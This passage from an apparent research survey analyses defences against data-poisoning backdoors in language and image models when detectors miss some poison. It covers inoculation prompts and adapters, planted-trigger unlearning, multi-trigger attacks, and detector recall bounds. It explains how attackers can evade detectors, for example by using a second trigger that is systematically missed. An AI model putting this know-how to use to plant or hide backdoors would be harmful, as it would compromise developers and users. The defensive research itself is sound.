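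Suppose a filter deletes 16 of the 20 poisoned examples and leaves the 99 clean ones. The formula gives $v \approx 0.28$, which is less than 0.63 but three times the effect of all 20 poisoned examples on their own. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning on it alone could therefore see almost no effect and wrongly approve it.

The regression is only a rough model of what a network does. It can't explain why Gemma-3-4b learned the German habit without clean data once there were about 50,000 poisoned lists, or why plain gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm, never produced it. All the language experiments used small models and constructed data. Their results don't contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that the amount of clean text made no difference, because the poison in that study had a visible response and always came with plenty of clean text.

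### Which examples should get the prompt

An inoculation prompt that appears only on flagged examples meets the condition for a trigger, since it is common among the poisoned examples and rarer among the clean ones. It also does nothing about missed poison, because the 200 missed examples in the confusion table would contain the attacker's trigger and response but no inoculation prompt. The prompt is absent at deployment too, and every training example that has the trigger without the prompt also has the attacker's response. The prompt can't absorb what the model learns from examples that don't contain it, just as a separate compartment couldn't absorb forest stories that never ran through it. Deleting the flagged examples would also leave the missed ones in the training data.

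| Which examples get the prompt | Poisoned examples without it | Clean examples with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples only | 200 | 4,950 |
| All examples | 0 | 99,000 |
| All except 5,000 random unflagged ones | About 11 | About 94,000 |

False alarms also cause a problem if the prompt simply tells the model to misbehave. Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged examples show any misbehaviour, and the attacker's trigger distinguishes them from the rest. In the regression, the prompt now takes the place of the task, and the false alarms take the place of the clean data. The model learns from the false alarms that the trigger, rather than the prompt, explains the misbehaviour. A conditional prompt, such as the one about an unusual token, should avoid this because normal answers are consistent with that prompt.

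*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tests a method close to the one in the last row of the table, called *stratified inoculation*. The trainer adds the inoculation prompt to every example except a small set that the trainer is confident is clean. Those examples get various other prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant ones and ones that explicitly forbid the unwanted behaviour.

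Their setting has no attacker's trigger. In 95% of the training examples, a wanted trait is paired with an unwanted one, such as speaking French with writing in capitals, or using technical terms with giving harmful financial advice. The remaining 5% show only the wanted trait. The method repeats these clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training positions, without increasing the total amount of training. When prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, models trained this way showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. This held in all six combinations of model and traits, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

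The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Inoculating everything can make good behaviour depend on the inoculation prompt, because the model is never trained on that behaviour with any other prompt. Stratified inoculation did almost as well as training entirely on clean data, which would have required 20 times as many different clean examples. But the clean examples have to show the wanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues used clean answers that were in neither French nor capitals, the model hardly learned to speak French.

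They also tested labelling errors by swapping responses between the two groups. Putting examples with the unwanted trait into the supposedly clean group substantially increased the unwanted behaviour. Mistakenly giving the inoculation prompt to clean examples made comparatively little difference. This suggests setting the detector to flag almost anything doubtful, the opposite of what unlearning needs. That would leave fewer clean examples, but repetition helped even when the clean set was only 1% of the data.

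It is uncertain how far this carries over to backdoors. In the table's last row, a random draw of 5,000 unflagged examples would contain about 11 poisoned ones, and repeating all 5,000 five times would show the model about 53 uninoculated copies of the attack. Choosing the examples with the least suspicious scores should do better. The false alarms may also be more harmful than they look. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried up to 50% clean responses under the inoculation prompt, whereas with 1% poison about 99% would be clean. Their experiments also had no trigger that could replace the prompt as the explanation for the bad behavior. Combining a conditional prompt with a small trusted set looks like a sensible next experiment.

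### Weakening the prompt's own backdoor

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, another write-up of the work, that stratified inoculation by design leaves the exact inoculation prompt as a trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to limit the damage.

One option is to deliberately pair some of the inoculation prompts with clean responses. The unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of responses replaced, so replacing half of them about halved it. False alarms can help in the same way, at least when there's no attacker's trigger to take over.

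In the other approach, examples with the unwanted trait get the inoculation prompt plus a clause that limits the prompt to cases where a particular password is present. Some clean examples get the prompt without the clause, or with a wrong password. After training, the right password brought out much more of the unwanted behaviour than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered versions of the right one. A company could then strip the password from users' requests, but it would be deploying a model with a backdoor it had installed itself, and relying on nobody finding another way to trigger the unwanted behaviour.

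### An adapter in place of a prompt

A prompt can only absorb behaviour that it can call up. If the model refuses, or can't yet do what the prompt asks, its predictions hardly change and neither does the pressure to learn. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a small set of added weights:

1. They train an adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait.
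2. They freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the task data, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. They discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

The method resembles confining the backdoor to removable parameters, except that the removable part already produces the behaviour before task training starts, so it doesn't have to learn the trigger faster than the rest of the network. Because the adapter is attached for all the task data, an example that the detector missed is treated the same as one that it caught.

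One experiment trained a model on French text encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, aiming to teach it French but not how to write in the cipher. A prompt couldn't make the model use the cipher, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning to do so. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to speak French but did not reliably learn the cipher, even though the task data contained no unencoded French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, and prompting failed in that case too.

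Averaged over nine set-ups, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than prompting. Versions with trainable gates, which vary how strongly the adapter acts, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals are wide, so the ranking could change. The basic adapter also left fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers than prompting, while the gated versions left more than the basic one.

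With poisoned data, the first step is the difficult one. Riché and colleagues generated data for the unwanted trait and filtered out examples that showed it only weakly. A defender would probably have to train the adapter on flagged examples instead, and false alarms among them would make the adapter absorb useful learning, as happens with reserved parameters. The defender therefore needs a detector with high precision, but can accept low recall if the few flagged examples represent the attack well.

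### Backdoors that the defender plants

Another family of defences doesn't require the defender to identify any poisoned examples. The defender installs backdoors with known triggers, then trains the model to ignore them, in the hope that this also removes unknown backdoors.

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) call their version MB-Defense. They start with 52,000 instruction-following examples, 20% of them poisoned so that a trigger makes the model answer abusively. The defender replaces 4% of the data with examples containing one of four two-letter triggers, such as "mn" or "bb", each paired with a meaningless string of words. The model trains on all the data, including the attacker's examples, and learns both sets of backdoors. The defender hopes the model will represent them as one general rule, roughly that strange inputs get strange outputs.

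The second stage tries to break that rule, using 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. For each instruction $x$ with its normal answer $y$, the defender makes a version $x_d$ containing one of the planted triggers, whose planted response is $y_d$. The loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

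where $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability for a response and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term is ordinary training on clean examples. The second rewards the model for preferring the normal answer to the planted one even when the planted trigger is present. The attacker's trigger appears nowhere in this stage.

These are the attack success rates for abusive answers, with further training on the 128 clean examples alone for comparison:

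| Attacker's trigger | Llama-2-7B: none / clean only / MB-Defense | Qwen3-8B: none / clean only / MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% / 80.3% / 0.9% | 48.6% / 30.7% / 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% / 94.5% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 79.8% / 0.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% / 91.3% / 0.5% | 82.1% / 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Writing style of GPT-4o | 83.5% / 1.8% / 0.0% | 60.6% / 7.3% / 0.0% |

The sentence-structure results are the most impressive, because that trigger looks nothing like a two-letter token and clean training barely affected it. Each rate comes from 218 test instructions, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

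The defence reduced ordinary performance, more for Qwen than for Llama. Llama followed instructions acceptably 51% to 55% of the time after the defence, compared with 58% for a model trained on clean data. Qwen did so 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 90%. Fine-mixing, an older defence that combines the model's weights with those of a clean model, preserved more of Qwen's performance, but the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 60% of the time.

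The results show that the full procedure does much more than clean training, but they don't establish that the backdoors merged. The second stage also teaches the model to answer normally when its input contains something odd, which might be enough by itself. Running that stage on a model without planted backdoors would help separate the two explanations. The attack was also conspicuous. Insults and random words are both far from a normal answer, and a backdoor that recommends a restaurant or runs a plausible command may have less in common with the planted ones.

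All such defences assume that unlearning one trigger can weaken another, an assumption that *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* investigates. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) measures the effects of the two steps separately. The first step, installing new backdoors, erased about 56% of the original ones, and the second erased nearly all of the rest. Some of the benefit may therefore come from new backdoors overwriting the old ones rather than merging with them. Overwriting can't fully explain MB-Defense, because there the model learns the attacker's and the defender's backdoors at the same time.

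An imperfect detector could still help to choose the 128 clean examples. Based on the confusion table, 128 examples drawn at random from the unflagged data have about a 24% chance of including any poison, compared with 72% for the same number drawn from all the data.

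## When the missed examples differ from the caught ones

Most experiments on imperfect flags drop some of the flags at random, so the missed poison has the same triggers in the same proportions as the caught poison. Goel and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They imagine a developer who thoroughly inspects a random part of the data, so that the poison found there is a random sample of all the poison. An automatic detector instead searches the whole dataset for particular traces and misses the examples that lack them. An attacker who knows which traces it looks for can try to plant only examples without them.

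### The same recall with two triggers

A detector that flags 800 of the 1,000 poisoned examples in the confusion table has 80% recall, regardless of which 200 it misses. In one case, all 1,000 examples have the same trigger and the detector misses 200 at random. In another, 800 have trigger A and 200 have trigger B, and the detector flags every example with trigger A and none with trigger B.

| Treatment | One trigger, random misses | Two triggers, every B missed |
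|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 200 examples still teach the trigger | 200 examples still teach B, none teach A |
| Unlearning | The flagged examples show what to remove | The flagged examples show only A |
| Replacing outputs | 20% of triggered examples have the attacker's response | 0% for A, 100% for B |
| Confinement, by the toy formula | 17% of the trigger's effect survives | 0% for A, 50% for B |

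Deletion does about equally badly in both cases, because 200 examples of a single trigger remain. The other methods lose most of their advantage over deletion. Selective Synaptic Dampening would not dampen any weight used only for B. Anti-Backdoor Learning would push the model away from A while still training it on the B examples as clean data. The 800 corrected examples pair A with a normal response, but B still predicts the attacker's response every time. Confinement also does worse, because absorption relies on missed examples resembling the flagged ones, as they did for Shilov and colleagues.

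Unlearning A may still weaken B if the model handles both triggers in much the same way. MB-Defense is designed to produce this effect with planted triggers. An inoculation prompt or adapter applied to all the training data doesn't depend on the flags, but it still has to elicit the behaviour that B teaches.

The defender may also not notice the failure, because the only triggers available for testing come from the caught examples, which all contain A. Attack success on those examples would be near zero after any treatment that worked on A, even if B still worked every time.

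Using two triggers helps the attacker only if the misses are systematic. If the same detector missed examples at random, it would leave about 160 examples of A and 40 of B, and 40 is probably too few for many backdoors.

### Several attacks in one dataset

Real detectors can behave much like the one in the two-trigger case. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven attacks into one CIFAR-10 training set, each with its own target class. Together the attacks poisoned about 8% of the images. The spectral signatures defence then removed 15% of the data, so it could have removed every poisoned image. The table gives attack success after retraining for this defence and for BaDLoss, the paper's proposed defence.

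| Trigger | No defence, all seven attacks | Spectral signatures, this attack alone | Spectral signatures, all seven | BaDLoss, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel patch | 91.6% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 1.7% |
| Single pixel | 35.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Blended random noise | 99.3% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Blended dimple pattern | 96.7% | 1.9% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| Stripes, correct labels | 45.4% | 23.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
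| Narcissus | 99.9% | 33.9% | 94.7% | 7.8% |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

With all seven attacks present, spectral signatures left three triggers below 4% and three above 90%. Some of this could happen even with random misses, since the attacks need different amounts of poison. Narcissus used only 25 images. That can't explain the dimple pattern, though, which the defence stopped when it was the only attack and missed completely when the other six were there. The low-loss detector from Anti-Backdoor Learning also did poorly, leaving four of the seven triggers above 70%. (Alex and colleagues deleted what it flagged instead of unlearning it, because unlearning was unstable in their tests.)

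BaDLoss doesn't assume that poison is learned quickly or slowly, only that it is learned differently. It adds 250 images known to be clean to the training data, trains for 30 passes and records the loss on every image after each pass. If $s_i$ is the resulting list of losses for image $i$, its anomaly score increases with

$$a_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in N_k(s_i)}\lVert s_i-g\rVert_2, \qquad k=50$$

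where $N_k(s_i)$ contains the 50 most similar lists among the known clean images. The defender deletes the 40% of images with the highest scores and retrains.

This method covers more kinds of attack but raises many false alarms. When 8% of the training images are poisoned, at least four fifths of the images it deletes must be clean. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. On traffic signs, the method reduced average attack success from 89% to 10%, but the frequency attack still worked 49% of the time. Alex and colleagues warn that the method may discard too many images from small classes, and that an attacker could try to make poisoned images that the model learns in the same way as clean ones.

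One attack can also make another more effective. On traffic signs, the single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time by itself and 93% alongside the others. The researchers suspect that the patch attack trained the network to focus on the same corner. A trigger may therefore need fewer poisoned examples in a dataset that someone else has also poisoned.

Multiple triggers usually coexist in the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with ten triggers, each on its own share of the images. The average attack success rate was 97.95%, against 97.96% when the same triggers were used one at a time. In two of the three labelling schemes tested, the triggers formed separate clusters in the model's internal features, so locating one cluster may not reveal another.

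They also tested five repair methods that use 500 clean images and none of the detector's flags. The best one prunes neurons that are sensitive to small adversarial changes. When all ten triggers had the same target class, it reduced average attack success to 9.7%, although one trigger still worked 43% of the time. When the poisoned label was the class after the image's true one, the average was 67.5%. The pruning may partly act on whatever produces the shared target, which would help against a missed trigger only if that trigger had the same target as the others. Li and colleagues report that combining unlearning with a second repair method reduced attack success to 3% or less, but they describe these tests as preliminary.

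Language models can also hold several backdoors at once. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained three small models on data containing three trigger phrases, such as "James Bond", with 150 poisoned examples each. Each phrase worked as well as it did alone, to within roughly two percentage points.

Similar triggers reinforced each other. With "James Bond" as the only trigger, the word "James" alone changed the answer 43% of the time, against a background error rate of about 20%. This rose to 71% when the training data also contained phrases that the model represents similarly, but stayed at 43% with more distant phrases. This suggests that a model treats close variants partly as one trigger, so unlearning a caught variant might weaken a missed one. The more the missed trigger differs from the caught one, the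 less a defender should count on this.

Some newer defences handle two triggers. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents one that looks for suspicious regions in an image and neutralises them. With two triggers in CIFAR-10, it lowered attack success from 91.6% to 3.5%. The paper warns that this does not guarantee protection against arbitrary triggers that interact. Triggers that vary from image to image still worked 16% of the time. The paper attributes this to such triggers being less likely to match the trigger patterns the defence has stored.

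### Poison that is not easier to learn

Many of the methods described so far, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, HARVEY and the product of experts, assume that a network learns the backdoor before the task. This is reasonable for an *all-to-one* attack, in which the trigger always goes with the same label, because the network has to learn only one simple rule.

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested two other kinds of attack. In an *all-to-all* attack, the poisoned label is the class after the true one, so the network has to recognise the object as well as the trigger. In an *untargeted* attack, each poisoned image gets a random label, and the attacker wants only a wrong prediction. With all-to-one poison, attack success approached 100% within the first ten passes through the data. With all-to-all poison it stayed below clean accuracy, and with untargeted poison it was sometimes close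 to zero.

They then ran five earlier detectors and their own, FLARE, on CIFAR-10. These are the results for BadNets, as recall and then false positive rate:

| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 99.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 10.0% | 0.7% / 9.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0% / 19.4% | 20.4% / 19.9% | 7.6% / 23.0% |
| MSPC | 99.1% / 13.1% | 11.7% / 16.8% | 9.4% / 10.5% |
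| IBD-PSC | 100.0% / 5.7% | 7.6% / 5.8% | 7.1% / 7.3% |
| CT | 100.0% / 6.7% | 4.1% / 2.6% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| FLARE | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

Across seven triggers, none of the five earlier detectors caught more than 35% of the all-to-all poison or 17% of the untargeted poison. Several flagged clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones, as the low-loss detector did with Narcissus. A defender who doesn't know this is happening can't correct for it with any choice of threshold or weight.

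FLARE takes an extreme value from every feature map in every layer, groups the images into two clusters and flags the more stable cluster. It caught at least 95% of the all-to-all poison for every trigger. Its lowest recall was 80.5%, for an untargeted attack that slightly warps the image. But it assumes that poisoned images cluster tightly because they share a trigger, and using two clusters may suit one trigger better than several.

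All-to-all attacks give the attacker less control, since the trigger can't turn every image into the same chosen class. But many harmful behaviours in a language model also depend on the rest of the input. In this respect, a trigger that makes a model comply with whatever harmful request comes next is closer to an all-to-all attack than to one that always produces the same string.

Ease of learning also depends on the amount of poison. Alex and colleagues found that blended random noise was harder to learn than ordinary images when little of the data was poisoned, and easier when enough of the data was poisoned. If a filter removes part of the poison, a detector that looks for fast learning could therefore have more trouble finding the rest.

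### Poison that does not stand apart

Other detectors, including spectral signatures, assume that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in the model's internal features. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks designed to violate that assumption without any control over training. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the strongest detector tested, SPECTRE, found 96% to 100% of the poison from six ordinary attacks, but 7% from one of the new attacks and none from the other. After the flagged images were deleted and the model was retrained, the new attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time, while none of the ordinary attacks succeeded more than 8% of the time.

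The images SPECTRE flagged were also of little use for unlearning. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the clean images, or roughly 250, and in the better of the two cases it caught about ten poisoned ones, a precision of around 4%.

One of the new attacks succeeded only 77% of the time even without a defence, and both became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 poisoned images. Qi and colleagues also found that when they knew which images were poisoned, there was still some difference between those and the clean ones. A better detector might be able to use that difference.

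Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a detector can't avoid such assumptions altogether, because without some assumption about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from the data's natural features. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify any image with an added hat as a cat. Natural data can contain such triggers too. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody poisoned the training set.

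Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on held-out examples with that feature, after training on exactly $k$ examples that have it. The feature's strength is what one more example adds:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that if the trigger isn't the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the planted one. This is a good argument for an image classifier, where one wrong label is much like another. It seems weaker when the attacker's response is something a model would never learn from clean data, such as running a command from a stranger's server. Flagging the strongest feature also offers little protection against a second trigger. If trigger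 A is stronger than trigger B, the detector will flag A, and the defender would have to run it again on the remaining data to have a chance of finding B.

### Whether the defender can learn the attacker's rule

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a trigger rule that only the attacker can recognise. This theoretical result gives the defender some hope. Such a rule would be like a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature.

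Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a sample $S$ of inputs labelled by $V$, and training on it produces a backdoored model. Let $F$ be a test that returns 1 if the backdoor fires on a given input. Then

$$h_S(x) = F(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

is itself a classifier for triggers. If the backdoor fails to fire on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the error of $h_S$ is at most the larger of the two. A backdoor that works well is therefore also an accurate trigger detector. A defender with as many labelled observations as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get an equally good one. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

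Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's model distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both models' accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. In that case, the attacker's model had memorised much of its training data, but the backdoor did not work on new inputs.

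The result needs several conditions, and a defender with low recall may not meet them:

| Condition | In the two-trigger case |
|---|---|
| The trigger rule reaches the model only through labels | Possible for dirty-label attacks, but not if the attacker also tailors the inputs to the rule |
| The defender can inspect the model and everything it takes as input | Yes, for a developer who trains the model |
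| The defender has as many labelled observations as the attacker used | No, 800 triggered examples against 1,000 |
| The observations are a random sample of the inputs on which the backdoor must work | No, they include A but not B |
| The labels are correct, or wrong at random less than half the time | No, the label is wrong for every example of B |

The shortage of examples probably matters least, since attackers often plant more than they need. The type of error matters much more. Under a related theorem in the paper, the defender can tolerate random label errors at a rate $\eta$ below one half with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much data. In the original confusion table, 5,150 of the 100,000 flags are wrong, or about 5%. If those errors were random, the defender would need only about a quarter more data. But if the detector systematically misses examples of B, no amount of data it labels will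 help, because it will mislabel each new example of B too.

The defender might also mistake the result for a success. Suppose half of the test inputs are triggered, with A and B in the same four-to-one ratio. A classifier that recognises A perfectly but has never seen B would be right 90% of the time. That is higher than the 80% to 88% that Kaneko's defenders scored against three published attacks when trying to learn the whole rule.

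The theorem shows that learning the rule is no harder than installing it once the defender has representative observations, but Kaneko acknowledges that it doesn't show how to get them. Goel and colleagues propose using the known poison to find the rest, but they warn that learning theory suggests this may be impossible when the known set is small and the manipulation is hard to detect.

The defender may also be able to use the backdoored model to find what the detector missed. In one of Kaneko's experiments, the defender searched for inputs that made the model give the attacker's response, then labelled them by whether the backdoor fired. The triggers were combinations of one to ten strings that all had to be present. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it usually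 failed even with 10,000. The labels came from the model's behaviour, so a detector's blind spot would not affect them. But the defender has to know which response to search for. The caught examples show this only if B produces the same response as A, in which case the defender might find B without having flagged a single example of it.

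## Estimating and bounding the poison that remains

A developer can estimate a detector's precision by checking some of the flagged examples by hand. Recall also depends on the poisoned examples that the detector didn't flag, and only the attacker knows how many of those there are. Researchers can publish recall figures because they planted the poison themselves, and a developer can measure recall the same way.

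### Planting known poison

The developer adds $n$ poisoned examples of their own to a copy of the training data, runs the detector on the copy and counts the misses. They then throw the copy away, so the planted examples never reach the final model. Suppose the detector misses none of them. If its true miss rate is $p$ and each example is an independent trial, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

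$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 planted examples with no misses put the bound at about 1%. Three misses among the 300 would raise it to about 2.6%.

To convert the miss rate $p$ into a number of missed examples, the developer also needs to know how many of the attacker's examples the detector caught, $c$. The expected number missed is $cp/(1-p)$. If the detector caught 800, this is 200 at a miss rate of 20% and about eight at a miss rate of 1%.

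The independence assumption is often wrong. Many detectors look for a cluster of similar examples and flag either the whole cluster or none of it, so 300 examples with the same trigger may be closer to one trial than to 300. Running the detector several times with a different planted trigger each time would be safer, but it gives a much weaker bound. Ten runs without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure on another such trigger is below 26%.

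Some detectors, such as TraceGuard, can miss a far larger share of the poison when it is scarce. A test with a lot of planted poison could therefore make a detector look much better than it would be against an attacker who uses little.

Above all, the bound applies only to poison like the planted kind, because the calculation treats the planted examples as a random sample of the poison the detector will be used on. Testing spectral signatures with BadNets poison, for example, would not show how badly they do against Narcissus. Planting several kinds of poison gives a separate bound for each. If the developer divides 300 examples equally among ten kinds, each bound is about 9.5% even with no misses, and an eleventh kind still has no bound.

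Even poison with the same trigger and target may not be similar enough. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that inspect a finished model rather than its training examples. They varied how intensely the model trained on the poison by changing the learning rate, the number of training passes and the poisoned share of the data. In one case, these changes cut a detector's accuracy on backdoored models from 100% to 0%. An attacker who only supplies data can't set the learning rate, but can choose how much poison to plant.

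### A test of tolerance

Researchers can test how well a training method tolerates a detector's errors without using a real detector. Because they know which examples are poisoned, they can assign the flags themselves and produce any combination of recall and false positive rate. With a real detector, both usually change together, so it's hard to tell which error did the damage. Goel and colleagues varied recall by itself, but every example they flagged was poisoned.

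A sound test would vary the two rates separately and report the missed poison as a number as well as a share. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that defences that split the data miss more poisoned examples when there are more of them, and that attack success then rises. The same recall can therefore leave very different amounts of poison. It also helps to hold the missed number fixed while changing recall:

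| Planted | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 50 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 200 |

Deletion should do about equally well in all three rows, because it leaves the same 200 examples in the data. A method that learns from the caught examples should do better in the lower rows. If it doesn't, the extra flags aren't helping.

Researchers should test each combination with two patterns of misses, one that leaves a random sample of the poison unflagged and one that leaves every example of one trigger unflagged. They should then train with the method and with plain deletion on the same flags, and measure attack success and clean accuracy. They should also vary the attack. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) took a backdoor that an earlier defence, fine-pruning, had removed and trained it again with different settings, such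 as another learning rate or batch size. Fine-pruning then failed because clean inputs now activated the backdoor's neurons too.

Four levels of recall, three false positive rates, two patterns of misses and five repeats require 120 training runs for each method. Varying one rate at a time around a central setting would halve that number, which may be necessary for language models.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

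Nearly every method has a setting, such as a threshold or learning rate, that affects whether it works. A researcher can try several values and keep the one with the lowest attack success on triggered test inputs, but a real defender has no such inputs. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) criticises competitions that let participants tune their defences on models poisoned with the same or similar attacks as those in the final test, which arguably makes the defences supervised. Some competitions also supply clean models, but a defender who had a clean model could use it instead of the poisoned one.

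Testing against planted poison is a fairer way to choose a defence's settings. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, used trusted data to plant a BadNets backdoor and tuned their defence against it. Their repair method then worked against all six data-poisoning attacks they tested and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. It needed trusted images equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. This is encouraging because settings tuned on a simple patch also worked against subtler triggers.

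In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) plant a known backdoor in copies of the language model classifier they want to inspect. They keep the detector settings that give the highest true positive rate with a false positive rate below 10%.

A developer who tunes a detector on planted examples needs a fresh batch to estimate its recall. The settings were chosen to suit the first batch, so recall measured on that batch will probably be too high. Using different triggers in the second batch would also test whether the settings work on triggers that weren't used for tuning.

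### How researchers evaluate defences

Published evaluations are usually much narrower than this. The review that Abad and colleagues published in November 2025 covers 183 papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Besides the heavy reliance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluates on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Considers an attacker who adapts to the defence | 58% |
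| Releases source code | about 80% |
| Reports running time | about 5% |
| Measures how inconspicuous the attack is | 5% (9 papers) |

The review describes tests against adaptive attackers as rare, which seems inconsistent with its own count that 58% of papers considered such an attacker, though some of those papers may not have tested against one thoroughly. Most papers used three datasets and between one and five attacks. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most popular dated from 2021.

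Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 15 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three image datasets. The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing. The team used the default settings from each defence's published code, because most papers had found their settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in a new situation. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences, but a developer who downloads the code and doesn't know the attack would be in roughly the same position.

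Results depended heavily on the amount of poison. On CIFAR-100, average attack success after the spectral signatures defence rose from 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 95% with 20% poisoned, though some of that rise is probably due to the attacks themselves becoming stronger. Chance also affected the results. Across ten repeats of one BadNets experiment, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated a lot for more than half of them. Many comparisons in this field rest on a single run, so small differences between methods in them mean very little.

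### A guarantee by majority vote

An alternative to estimating the missed poison is to train in a way that provably tolerates a certain amount of it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others. It affects only the classifier trained on that part, and so changes at most one vote.

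The most damage an attacker can do with one vote is to move it from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer cannot change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

$$\rho = \left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

If the winner has 180 votes and the runner-up 40, the prediction tolerates about 70 changes (69 if a tie would go to the runner-up). Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the prediction tolerates only about 35 edited examples.

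The developer doesn't need to know the trigger for the guarantee to hold. The developer sees the votes of classifiers that may have trained on missed poison. If the margin is 140 votes and the data contains at most 70 added examples, training without those examples would have given the same answer. This protects against a backdoor only if that answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method therefore assumes the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison.

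Filtering the data first can extend the guarantee to attacks that plant many more examples. With 90% recall, an attacker who plants 700 examples gets an average of 70 past the filter, but if misses are random, more than 70 get through nearly half the time. For 95% confidence that no more than 70 remain, the attacker must have planted at most about 580.

### How a detector can break the guarantee

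Combining the two has a more serious problem. The guarantee counts every difference between the training data and what it would have been without the attack. Many detectors train a model on the suspect data or compare examples with each other, so poison can change which *clean* examples they flag, and each of those changes also counts as a difference.

In the confusion table, the detector wrongly flags 4,950 clean examples. Suppose that without the poison it would have flagged the same number, but 50 of them would have been different examples. Deletion then removes 50 clean examples that would have stayed and keeps 50 that would have been removed. That makes 100 changes, which exceeds the limit of 70 even if the detector catches all of the poison.

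One solution is to run the detector separately inside each part. The filter is then a step in training that part's classifier, so the guarantee holds. However, an example that the detector catches can still change which other examples in its part are flagged, so it also counts as a planted example. The guarantee therefore covers 70 planted examples again instead of 700, and better recall no longer raises that number.

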